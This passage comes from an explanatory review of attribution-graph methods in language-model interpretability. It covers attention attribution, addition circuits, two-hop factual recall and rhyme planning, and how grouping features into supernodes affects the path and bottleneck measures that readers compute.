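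The reader also needs to know which attention heads carry an edge. The number of possible chains of heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer of attention and they can calculate each head's share of it. They lose the exact addition that transcoders provide, because their edges through MLPs are only gradient estimates that may not hold far from the prompt.

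In the Aunt Sally example, this revealed two steps. Some heads first copy information from "Aunt" to the "Sally" that follows it, where features for the name of an aunt or uncle become active. Other heads, at the second "Aunt", then attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from what these heads could match, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt. The first "Aunt" therefore reaches the output by a route that the original graph couldn't show.

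In another example, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the question says red. In both cases, the features behind the answer receive strong input from features on "banana", and the differences between those inputs don't explain the answer. However, different heads carry the edges, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Boosting one "red" feature on the query side while suppressing one "yellow" feature was enough to turn "Yes" into "No". A list of the tokens that reach the answer, even with their total influence, would not show this mechanism.

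This addition is also hard to describe in the vocabulary of graph tasks. In the 2006 taxonomy an edge joins two nodes, which a node-link diagram shows as a line and a matrix view as a cell. An attention score depends on two features, and it affects an edge between features. Asking which pair of features made a head attend to "Sally" resembles an adjacency task, but the neighbours come in pairs and affect an edge instead of a node. Kamath and colleagues handle this with a separate list that opens from an edge.

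Their method doesn't fully explain attention patterns either. Softmax normalizes scores across positions, so a head may attend to one word partly because the others scored low. Information about those other positions is available, but a reader has to search for it by hand. Error nodes also remain a problem. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found that "correct answer" features led the model to option B, but error nodes hid much of how the model had identified the correct answer.

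Lindsey and colleagues noted in their joint review that nobody had yet reproduced this kind of extension on open models. The team that develops OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, a software package for studying the insides of models, has since done so. In February 2026 it introduced complete replacement models, which replace the attention layers as well as the MLPs. They replace attention with Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes. Each layer gets far more heads than the original model has, but only a few are active at each token, and each writes along a single direction. A Lorsa head can therefore serve as a node in the graph, much as a feature does.

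Since April 2026, anyone has been able to make such graphs of the small open model Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). Attention nodes appear as triangles and transcoder features as circles. A reader tracing a path can click on a triangle to see which features contributed most to where it attended, individually and in pairs.

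Other researchers explain attention scores with different units. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for small sets of directions in which queries and keys line up when a score is high. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the model's weights into components and breaks each attention score into contributions from pairs of these components. Its interactive figure lets a reader choose which pairs to add up and see the resulting scores.

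Researchers can also change the model so that it has less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) retrained existing models with a penalty on every connection between positions, while requiring them to predict text about as well as before. GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of its attention connections and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 0.44%, with slightly higher prediction errors. With so few connections left, researchers can feasibly identify the heads behind an edge in an attribution graph. But the graph then describes the retrained model, and the original may have used a different route.

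Most new graphs still leave out attention patterns. *DifFRACT*, from June 2026, treats them as constants and leaves explaining them to future work. Arora and colleagues' gradients don't pass through queries and keys, so their input attributions have the same gap. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, from August 2026, uses *circuit-tracer*, whose edges also depend on fixed patterns. In any of these graphs, a word like "National" could strongly affect the output and still have no path to it.

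## The addition graph: where two inputs meet

The last digit of 36 + 59 depends on both numbers, so a reader who wants to know how a model finds it has to look for the nodes that combine information from both. In the acronym graph, by contrast, a reader can follow a separate path for each letter of "DAG", because each letter comes from one word of the prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which it completed with 95. They included the prefix "calc:" only because their 18-layer research model adds much better with it.

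With addition, unlike most subjects, researchers can test a feature on every possible input. For each feature active at the equals sign, Ameisen and colleagues plotted its activity for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Features that respond to one of the numbers, which they call add features, make horizontal or vertical stripes on this grid. Those that respond to a particular pairing, which they call lookup table features, make points, often repeated at regular intervals. Those that respond to the total, which they call sum features, make diagonals. The researchers also used the plots to correct some of their labels. Using only examples of ordinary text, they had labeled one feature as a sum feature for totals ending in 5, when it was a lookup table feature for 6 and 9.

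### Two estimates of one sum

In this graph's labels, an underscore stands for any digits and a tilde means "roughly", so "_6" is a number ending in 6 and "~59" is a number near 59.

The final-digit path begins with "_6" features at the first number and "_9" features at the second. The "_9" features feed "add _9", which is active at the equals sign. There, the lookup feature "_6 + _9" combines "add _9" with the 6 from the first number and feeds "sum = _5".

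Two other paths estimate the size of the total. In the more precise one, "add ~57" feeds the lookup feature "~36 + ~60", which feeds "sum ~92". The other has a vaguer lookup feature, "~40 + ~50".

Both "sum = _5" and "sum ~92" then feed the output and "sum = _95", which responds to totals whose last two digits are 95. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two estimates together are enough to give the right answer.

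The simplified graph has no node for carrying the 1, as people do on paper, and needs none because an estimate near 92 already includes the carry. Yet when Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had reached 95, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph they computed for its answer in that conversation had the same kinds of features as before.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) had already argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many neurons that each apply a simple rule. Ameisen and colleagues found features that apply similar rules, and their graph also shows how those features connect.

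### Three kinds of common connection

Finding "_6 + _9" is a common-connection task. For two given nodes, Lee and colleagues list the neighbours of each and keep the nodes on both lists. This procedure doesn't use edge direction, so in a directed graph a node can be on both lists for three different reasons.

| Kind of connection | Question about nodes X and Y | Example in the addition graph |
|---|---|---|
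| Shared target | What do both X and Y feed? | "_6 + _9", fed by "_6" and "add _9" |
| Shared source | What feeds both X and Y? | the token 59, which feeds features for its last digit and for its rough size |
| Node between | What does X feed that also feeds Y? | "add _9", between "_9" and "_6 + _9" |

Readers can use each kind of node connected to both X and Y to answer a different question about the model. A shared target may combine information from X and Y, a shared source is where the paths to X and Y split, and an intermediate node is a step on a path from one to the other. A reader who ignores the arrows gets all three in one list. Intermediate nodes are awkward to find in a matrix view because the reader has to compare X's column with Y's row, which run at right angles.

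A reader who starts from the tokens 36 and 59 has a harder job, because the two may meet only after several steps. The reader needs to find the first node on each route that both tokens can reach. A list of all the nodes both can reach doesn't help much, since it includes every node after the meeting point. In the invented graph from the first section, tokens a and b both reach r and y. They meet first at r, whose inputs p and q each carry information from only one of the two tokens.

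In a real graph, almost any late node receives a little influence from both number tokens. One remedy is to rank nodes by the smaller of the two tokens' total influences, which is large only if both tokens contribute. This smaller value is 0.32 for r and 0.324 for y, so the ranking would find the nodes where both tokens matter but would not show which node comes first.

Readers may learn nothing about the sum even from a strong shared target. Ameisen and colleagues found features that are active at the equals sign for most of the 10,000 addition problems. Even if both numbers feed such a feature, its activity doesn't distinguish 36 + 59 from most of the other problems.

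### Why a sum feature needs an intermediate step

Ameisen and colleagues argue that a model can't go straight from the two numbers to a feature for one exact total. Suppose a feature reads the two numbers directly. Before the threshold is applied, its total input for a + b is

f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b),

where g(a) is the contribution of the first number and h(b) that of the second, with any constant included in one of them. A feature for "the sum is 5" has to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

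f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = g(1) + h(4) + g(2) + h(3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

If both inputs on the left are above the threshold, their total is more than twice the threshold. The two inputs on the right have the same total, so at least one of them must also be above the threshold. The feature will therefore be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, and neither equals 5.

For example, let each number contribute its own value and set the threshold at 4.5. The feature is correctly active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 and inactive for 1 + 3, but it is also active for 2 + 4 and every larger sum. A single threshold can detect that a total is at least 5, but not that it is exactly 5.

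Lookup features solve this because each one handles a single combination. A feature for 1 + 4 doesn't have to be active for 2 + 3, which has its own lookup feature, so it can stay inactive for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. The sum feature then adds up the activity of the lookup features. Its input is no longer one term from each number, so the equation above doesn't apply. Ameisen and colleagues found this arrangement in the connections that hold across prompts, where features for totals ending in 5 receive input from lookup features such as "_6 + _9" and "_7 + _8".

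The same reasoning applies to "_6 + _9" itself, which responds to the two digits in either order, according to Lindsey and colleagues. If its input came directly from the two numbers, it could not be active for both 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 without also being active for 6 + 6 or 9 + 9. Add features may prevent this, since some of them respond to a condition on either number and so provide an earlier step.

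The argument shows that some intermediate step must exist, but not that it must be a lookup table. Ameisen and colleagues cite Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that models represent numbers partly as repeating patterns, like positions on a clock face, and could be adding with those. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes addition by the geometry of the model's internal states, which cluster around the ten digits and, within each cluster, separate by the incoming carry. The argument also assumes that g and h stay the same in all four sums. An attribution graph freezes attention and scaling for one prompt, but in the model they can change from one sum to another.

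### Both inputs or either

Two edges that end at the same feature don't show whether the feature needs both inputs. In the invented graph, r receives 0.6 from p and 0.4 from q, for a total of 1.0. Which inputs it needs depends on its threshold.

| Threshold of r | With p alone (0.6) | With q alone (0.4) | What r needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | active | active | either input |
| 0.5 | active | silent | p |
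| 0.8 | silent | silent | both inputs |

A node-link diagram or matrix of the graph would look the same in all three cases. The transcoder has a threshold for every feature, so software could display how far each total is above it, which would let a reader do this calculation. For addition, the plots of 10,000 sums show the answer more directly. A feature that needed only the 9 would appear as stripes, whereas the "_6 + _9" feature appears as a regular pattern of points.

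Interventions can also distinguish the cases, but one kind isn't enough. For a node with two inputs, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares removing one input from a prompt where both are present with restoring one to a prompt where both are missing. If the node needs both inputs, removing either has an effect, but restoring just one does nothing. If either input is enough, the results are reversed.

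In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this to sort the edges of a circuit. They call the two cases AND gates and OR gates, and add a third, the ADDER gate, where each input contributes its own share. Only removal fully reveals AND gates, only restoration fully reveals OR gates, and both reveal ADDER gates, so comparing the two tests shows which kind of gate an edge belongs to. In their experiments, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths for different functions that were all necessary. Most methods for finding circuits only remove inputs, so they can miss backup paths.

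In the addition graph, Ameisen and colleagues instead reversed the sign of a group's activity, at twice the original strength according to the chart of their results. Even a reversal at the original strength would hide the difference between the three cases for r. Reversing p leaves r with −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, and reversing q leaves it with 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Both are below all three thresholds, so r would become inactive whether it needed both inputs or only one. The evidence that "_6 + _9" needs both digits therefore comes from its plot, not the interventions.

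### Suppressing the 6 and the 9

The interventions are a better test of whether the paths are separate. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the last-digit features of either number, "_6 + _9", "sum = _5" and "sum = _95" all became less active, while the magnitude path, including "sum ~92", stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features "~30" or "~59" weakened the magnitude path without affecting the last-digit path.

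As in the acronym graph, the drop at the end of a direct edge, here in "_6 + _9", is weak evidence. The changes further along the path and in the answer are stronger evidence because they could have turned out differently.

With "_6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98. With "_9" suppressed, it answered 91. Both answers had the wrong last digit but were roughly the right size, as predicted from the graph.

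The graph didn't predict which wrong digit would appear. Ameisen and colleagues note that 98 ends in the same digit as 9 + 9, as if the model had used the remaining 9 twice. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should give an answer ending in the same digit as 6 + 6, which would be 92, but the model answered 91. They advise taking such explanations "with a grain of salt".

"Sum ~92" can't be the whole magnitude path, because it doesn't explain the first digit of 98 on its own. If the model simply chose the number closest to 92 that ends in 8, it would answer 88. Ameisen and colleagues credit other magnitude signals with preserving the 9.

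A reader could hardly have predicted the new digit from a graph of active features, because the features that produce it may be inactive on the original prompt. Across prompts, "add _9" also promotes the lookup features "_9 + _9" and "_0 + _9". Either could become active once the 6 is gone, and each would lead to a different last digit. Suppressing "_6 + _9" itself spread the model's predictions over a range of about five numbers, with no clear replacement.

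Replacing a feature with a specific alternative allows a sharper prediction. Lindsey and colleagues found that "_6 + _9" is also active in ordinary text where the next number depends on such a sum. In one example, the model has to complete a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* with the year. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced "_6 + _9" with "_9 + _9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which has the last digit implied by 9 + 9 = 18. The replacement worked even though the text contained no written arithmetic, which is good evidence that the feature does what its label describes.

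Swaps of this kind have worked less well for carries. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could read the carry from a model's internal activity but couldn't reliably control it. They paired problems so that one had a carry into a given column and the other didn't, and swapping the carry should change only one digit of the answer. On 64 such pairs, the swap never produced the complete expected answer. Perhaps the models have no separate carry to swap, much as the simplified Haiku graph has no node for one. But the paper also leaves open the possibility that the researchers intervened in the wrong place or exchanged the wrong part of the activity.

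## The Michael Jordan and Dallas graphs: routes and bottlenecks

In the addition graph, readers look for where the model combines the two numbers. In a graph for a factual question, they more often want to know how the model got from the prompt to the answer, and whether it had to pass through an intermediate idea. In the 2006 taxonomy, these are the connectivity tasks of finding a path and finding a node whose removal would disconnect the graph. Both tasks need new definitions that account for edge weights to work well on an attribution graph.

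### Two routes to "basketball"

Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer research model the text "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and it assigned "basketball" a probability of 65%. The model had to combine two pieces of information, that the answer is a sport and that the person is Jordan, and a reader would want to know how it did so.

The simplified graph has two main routes. The sport route starts at the tokens "plays" and "sport" and leads through features for sport and for saying the name of a sport. These promote "basketball", but also "football" and other sports. The Jordan route starts at a group of features labeled "Michael Jordan and other celebrities" and leads through features for discussions of basketball, which promote "basketball" and suppress "football".

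The Jordan route begins with a mixed group of features that the diagram shows as one box. Some respond to "Michael", one in the first layer already recognises the full name, some are for other celebrities, and some also respond to unrelated things. One of these responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name. The box therefore hides much of how the model gets from a name to knowledge about a person.

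When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed either the sport features or the Jordan features, the score for "basketball" changed a lot, but the other group changed comparatively little. This supports the idea that the routes run in parallel, because suppressing a group should weaken whatever depends on it. Suppressing the basketball features in the middle of the Jordan route also changed the output a lot.

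Both routes contribute to the logit of "basketball", but they don't contribute equally to the choice of basketball over football. Suppose the sport route adds 4 to the logits of both words, while the Jordan route adds 2 to "basketball" and subtracts 1 from "football". The sport route then provides two thirds of the total added to "basketball", but the Jordan route accounts for the whole difference of 3 between the two words. A reader who wants to know why the model chose basketball should trace the difference between the two logits rather than the logit of "basketball" alone.

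### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model used two-hop reasoning, first identifying the state as Texas and then recalling its capital, or had memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

The Dallas graph gives evidence that the model reaches "Austin" both through Texas and by a route that skips it. Features for Dallas feed features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" feed "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" features then both promote "Austin", partly through direct edges to the output and partly through "say Austin" features. There is also a direct edge from Dallas to "say Austin", which bypasses Texas.

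That edge is a real shortcut because it links Dallas to the answer, Austin, without passing through Texas. The route from "capital" through "say a capital" also avoids Texas, but it promotes capitals in general and can't by itself pick out Austin. The direct edge from Texas to the output skips only the "say Austin" features.

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group of features by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activity. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals. These results are consistent with two separate routes that meet shortly before the output.

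In a more specific test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the intermediate step. They first ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and got a graph of the same shape, with California features where the Texas ones had been. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Some other replacements, which didn't represent US states, needed stronger activation to change the answer, perhaps because they fitted less naturally into the rest of the circuit.

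A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced "Sacramento", so the swap is good evidence that the model can look up a capital from whichever state these features represent. But it doesn't show how much the original answer depended on the Texas features, because the researchers chose how strongly to intervene and may have overridden the memorised link.

Researchers could measure the shortcut by suppressing the Dallas features while holding the Texas features at their original activity. Any drop in the score of "Austin" would then have to come through connections that bypass the Texas features. Hanna and Ameisen similarly froze all other features to isolate the direct effects of planning features.

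### Why the shortest path is the wrong target

In both graphs, the route with the fewest edges skips the step that the reader cares about. Dallas connects directly to "say Austin", and the Jordan features connect directly to "basketball". A reader who looked for the shortest path would report these edges and leave out Texas and the basketball features.

A better target is the strongest route, where a route's strength is the product of its edge shares. In the invented graph, token b's direct edge to y has a strength of 0.100, but its three-edge route through q and r, with shares of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, has a strength of 0.224.

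Ordinary shortest-path software can still find the strongest route if each share *s* is replaced by a length of −ln(*s*). Adding these lengths is equivalent to multiplying the shares, so the strongest route has the smallest total length. The direct edge from b to y has a length of 2.30, while the route through q and r has a length of 0.22 + 0.92 + 0.36 = 1.50.

This measure also depends less on the kind of transcoder. In the per-layer graph for Copenhagen, one path ran through a long series of features that passed on the same information. If each feature gets nearly all its input from the one before, the series adds many edges to the path but hardly reduces its strength.

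But the strongest single route can change when a transcoder splits one feature into several. Suppose three identical features replace r, each providing a third of r's contribution to y. The route from b through q then splits into three routes, each with a strength of about 0.075. The direct edge, still at 0.100, becomes the strongest single route even though the computation hasn't changed. Readers should group similar features before comparing routes, or add up the routes that pass through the same group.

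A reader can also ask how much of the output depends on a particular edge, whatever route led up to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, call this the edge's attribution flow. They multiply the edge's share by the receiving node's contribution to the output. In the invented graph, the flow through the edge from q to r is 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.28, the sum of 0.224 from b and 0.056 from c.

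Arora and colleagues tested how well such scores identify important edges, using sentences where Llama 3.1 8B had to choose a singular or plural verb. A circuit with about a tenth of the candidate edges between the 1,000 most important neurons preserved over 80% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Scores based on direct effects worked better than those based on total effects, which also include paths through other neurons.

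### Bottlenecks as shares

In everyday language, a bottleneck is a place that most traffic has to pass through. Articulation points are a poor guide to such places, even if the search for them follows the arrows. In the invented graph, r is a bottleneck by this test only for c, the least important token. Removing r cuts c off from y, but a can still reach y through p, and b has a direct edge to y.

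Shares give a more useful answer:

| Token | Total influence on y | Part that passes through r | Share through r |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.620 | 0.420 | 68% |
| b | 0.324 | 0.224 | 69% |
| c | 0.056 | 0.056 | 100% |
| All tokens | 1.000 | 0.700 | 70% |

So 0.70 of y's input passes through r, although two of the three tokens could reach y without it. For a single token, the amount that passes through a node is the token's total influence on that node multiplied by the node's total influence on the output. For token a and node r, this is 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42.

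By the same measure, p carries 0.62 and q carries 0.28. The figures for p, q and r add up to more than 1 because some routes pass through two of them. The same double counting can occur in a group such as Texas, whose features may feed each other, so a reader should measure a group's share by removing the whole group and seeing how much is left. Removing both p and r from the invented graph leaves only b's direct 0.1 reaching y, so the pair carries 0.9.

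Readers learn little from counting the separate components of a pruned attribution graph, another connectivity task, because nearly all the nodes that survive pruning have a path to the output and so belong to the same component. It is more useful to ask whether two routes stay separate until they reach the output. Ameisen and colleagues tested this in the Jordan graph by suppressing one group and measuring the other.

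### When the share and the effect of suppression differ

A reader who asks whether the model "went through" Texas may want to know what share of the answer's input passed through the Texas features, or what the model would have answered without them. The share can be large even if removing the features would leave the answer unchanged, or small even if removing them would change it.

Setting p to zero can reduce the output by more than p's share. Suppose r has a threshold of 0.5. With p at zero, r receives only 0.4, from q, and becomes inactive. The output loses the 0.2 that came directly from p and all 0.7 from r, a total of 0.9, although p's share is only 0.62.

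It can also be smaller if another part of the model compensates. Suppose r normally suppresses a feature s that could contribute 0.5 to y. Setting r to zero removes 0.7 but lets s become active, so y loses only 0.2. The graph would not show this, because s was inactive on the original prompt.

The size of the effect also depends on the strength of the intervention. Reversing r's activity instead of setting it to zero lowers y from 1.0 to −0.4, which is twice r's share. Since Lindsey and colleagues used negative multiples, the size of their effects doesn't measure the share of the answer that passed through each group.

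Hanna and Ameisen measured both quantities in their study of "a" and "an". They calculated the share of the prompt's total influence on the output that passed through planning features, such as those for *accountant*. This share tended to be higher when a model correctly chose "an" than when it failed, but it was never large. Even so, setting the planning features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that much of the influence passes through features that raise the scores of both "a" and "an" without affecting the choice between them, much as the sport route does for "basketball" and "football".

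In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for alternative routes to the same fact. They used 2,000 prompts for each of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. One prompt was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completed with "German".

Their paths consist of layers instead of features. To test whether the model needed a layer to process the name "Angela Merkel", they gave that layer the information from a similar prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", they left the layer out of the path. They repeated this until the path contained only layers the model needed.

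They then allowed the path to end at a later layer and searched again. In 80.1% of cases for Llama and 82.7% for Qwen, they found a different path that also led to the right answer. These alternatives were longer, averaging 9.47 layers in Llama, compared with 5.91 for the original paths.

This makes a failed suppression experiment hard to interpret. If researchers suppress a route and the answer stays the same, the model may not have used that route, or it may have switched to another one. Hochman and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues, who had earlier observed this kind of self-repair and called it the hydra effect. Hochman and colleagues couldn't tell whether models normally use the alternative paths, which may be leftovers from training. They expect models to have more such paths than their search could find.

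Ameisen, Lindsey and their colleagues hold much of the model fixed when they intervene, which leaves less room for compensation. Their results may therefore overstate how much the model depends on a node, but a change of answer under these conditions still shows that the node can affect the output.

### The two-hop circuit in open models

Because an attribution graph covers only one prompt, researchers have also looked for the two-hop circuit on other prompts and in other models.

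Arora and colleagues studied 50 questions about state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features. For the Dallas question, they traced 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups: Dallas, Texas, state, capital, "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though both the model and the kind of node were different. But the researchers knew the earlier result when they chose the 23 neurons, so the match isn't a fully independent discovery.

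The researchers' interventions are better evidence. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. The "state" neurons had enough influence to appear in the graph, but the top answer didn't depend on them in this test. The researchers chose a separate intervention strength for each group, so the results don't show which group matters most.

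They also tested one "say a capital" neuron on all 50 questions. Changing its activity switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". A reader would expect this if the model had completed only the first of its two reasoning steps.

Other tests have found similar routes. According to Hanna and Ameisen, the two-hop circuit in Google's small open model Gemma-2 2B looks much like Claude's. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces the Dallas prompt in the same model with a different method that also covers attention. Some of the signals it found concern patterns such as "X containing Y", which may help the model connect a city to its state. The paper's interactive viewer can hide every node that has no connection to the output, so readers don't have to check for that connection themselves, which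 is one of the simplest connectivity tasks.

An automated method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 graphs for questions about the capitals of states and countries.

### Planned rhymes

Lindsey and colleagues make a similar claim about an intermediate node in their research on rhyming poems, but this node represents a word that the model hasn't written yet. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They traced that word back to the line break, where features for the sound of "it" fed features for "rabbit" and "habit".

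To test this step, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a feature for "green". This affected the final word only when they did it at the line break. However, they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied.

The position of this intermediate step varies between models. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that intervening at either the last word of the first line or the line break after it can change the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, intervening at the line break doesn't work. A Gemma feature for words that rhyme with "night" tends to be active at both positions, while a similar feature in Llama is active on the rhyming words but not on the line break.

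Finding information about a rhyme inside a model isn't enough to show that the model uses that information. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore distinguishes between places where researchers can read the coming rhyme and places where replacing the model's internal state changes the rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard for calling something a plan. An internal representation of a word must cause the model both to say that word later, which they call forward planning, and to write a context that suits the word, which they call backward planning. In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model might already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from saying "Austin". But the model would probably still write "is" without it, so this would be forward planning only.

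They tested five Qwen-3 models on 985 first lines of couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a perfect rhyme. In the larger models, attribution graphs showed a fairly consistent route. The models began the second line with little sign of planning. Near its end, features for an approaching line ending caused the models to attend to the end of the first line and copy its rhyme features. Those features then promoted a suitable last word.

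Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and activated those for a different rhyme. The larger models then produced a perfect rhyme with the new sound about 40% of the time, and up to 60% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. This is evidence of forward planning, because the features at the end of the first line affected a word the model wrote much later.

The intervention also changed the earlier words in the second line. To test whether these changes prepared for the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the altered second lines and let the model finish them with the new rhyme features still active. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases. This counts against strong backward planning, because if the altered words had been preparing for the new rhyme, the model should have produced it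 more often after them.

Hanna and Ameisen did find signs of planning over shorter distances. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word, such as "night", became active a few words early, before the model wrote "in the night". When they activated such features in children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a phrase that led up to the word. The effect depended heavily on how strongly they activated the features, and few outputs were coherent and used the word in a suitable context.

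## Grouping and naming features

The box labelled "Texas" in the Dallas graph stands for several features that Lindsey and colleagues merged and named. Before a reader can find a route from Dallas to Austin, someone has to label the features and decide which ones to merge into supernodes. The published diagrams for the acronym, addition and Jordan prompts also depend on these choices, and different labels or groupings could change what a reader concludes from them.

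### How people label and group features

To label a feature, Ameisen and colleagues look at short texts in which it is active and at the tokens it most strongly promotes or suppresses. Input features, which are common in early layers, are easy to label because they respond to one word or a few closely related ones. Output features are easy too, because they promote particular tokens. Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract, and the researchers may also look at the features connected to them. They sometimes started from labels written by a language model but generally found human labels more reliable.

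Using a feature's neighbours as evidence for its label is risky. If a reader calls a feature "Texas" partly because it gets input from "Dallas", the edge between them will look sensible even if the label is wrong. The texts that activate the feature and the tokens it promotes are safer evidence, because they don't come from the graph the reader is trying to interpret.

The three "Digital" features in the acronym graph show why readers group features. They respond to the word "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalization. For this prompt, only the word's initial D matters, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat them as one supernode. A reader studying how the model handles capital letters would have to keep them separate.

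Their rules for grouping are loose for this reason. They may group features that are active in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output, or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to make about the mechanism. They generally want the features in a supernode to promote each other and to affect later nodes in the same direction. They didn't measure how coherent their groups were, and left readers to judge that.

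Grouping is necessary partly because features are often narrower than the ideas people want to discuss. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A box labelled "say during" would therefore contain different features on different prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism. Larger transcoders seem to make this worse, because their features are more specific.

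### Supernodes among the graph tasks

A supernode can be either a cluster or a group, as the 2006 taxonomy defines them. Features that promote each other are linked, as in a cluster, and features that respond to the same word share an attribute, as in a group. The "Digital" features also have the same later neighbours, which a reader could check with a common-connection task. Software that looks only for densely linked nodes could miss these features, because features can connect to the same later nodes without connecting to each other.

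Lee and colleagues listed naming a group among their high-level tasks but didn't break it into steps. Saket and colleagues described much of what a reader does once the groups exist. They drew up 29 tasks by interviewing experts and studying how people use programs that draw groups of nodes as regions or coloured lines. They sorted the tasks by the information a reader needs.

| Category | Example from the taxonomy | Similar question about an attribution graph |
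|---|---|---|
| Group only | Find the neighbours of a group | Which supernodes does "Texas" feed? |
| Group and node | Find the group with the most nodes | Which supernode contains the most features? |
| Group and link | Find the most densely connected group | In which supernode do the features feed each other most? |
| Group and network | Find the group whose member has the most links | Which supernode contains the best-connected feature? |

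Fourteen of the 29 tasks need only the groups. They include versions of all four topology tasks, such as finding the groups reachable from a group, the neighbors two groups share, and the shortest path between two groups. Most readers of a published circuit diagram are doing tasks of this kind.

All 29 tasks start from existing groups, so none covers forming or naming them. The taxonomy also assumes that groups don't overlap, but a feature can fit more than one. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* describes a feature in a small open model that responds mostly to "Dallas" but also, more weakly, to Texas and its counties. A reader who must put this feature in one group has to choose between the city and the state, and the choice affects how strong the path from one to the other looks.

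### How merging changes later tasks

Saket and colleagues simplify a graph by treating each group of nodes as a single node and linking two groups if any of their members are linked. In their example of a courier company, the best route for a parcel from the US to India runs through the UK and Italy. The simplified graph shows only that parcels from North America to Asia pass through Europe. This graph is easier to read, but it would look the same if the UK and Italy were no longer linked, even though parcels might then be stuck in the UK.

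The same can happen with features. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the weight of an edge from a supernode S to a supernode T as

W(S→T) = Σₜ e(t) × Σₛ A(t, s) / Σₜ e(t),

where *t* runs over the features in T and *s* over those in S. A(t, s) is the share of *t*'s input that comes from *s*, and e(t) is the fraction of *t*'s input that comes from outside T. In words, they add up what each feature in T receives from S and then average over the features in T. Features that get most of their input from within T count for less.

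Suppose a reader of the invented graph merges p and q into one supernode, M. Both get all their input from tokens, so they count equally in the average. M receives 0.5 of its input from a (the average of 1.0 and 0), 0.4 from b and 0.1 from c. It provides all of r's input and 0.2 of y's.

The merged graph has a route from c through M to y. No single feature provides this route, because c feeds only q, and q doesn't feed y directly. The edge from c to M comes from q, and the edge from M to y comes from M's other member. In the full graph, c can reach y only by the longer route through q and r.

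Merging also changes how much each token seems to matter:

| Token | Total influence on y before merging | After merging p and q |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.620 | 0.450 |
| b | 0.324 | 0.460 |
| c | 0.056 | 0.090 |

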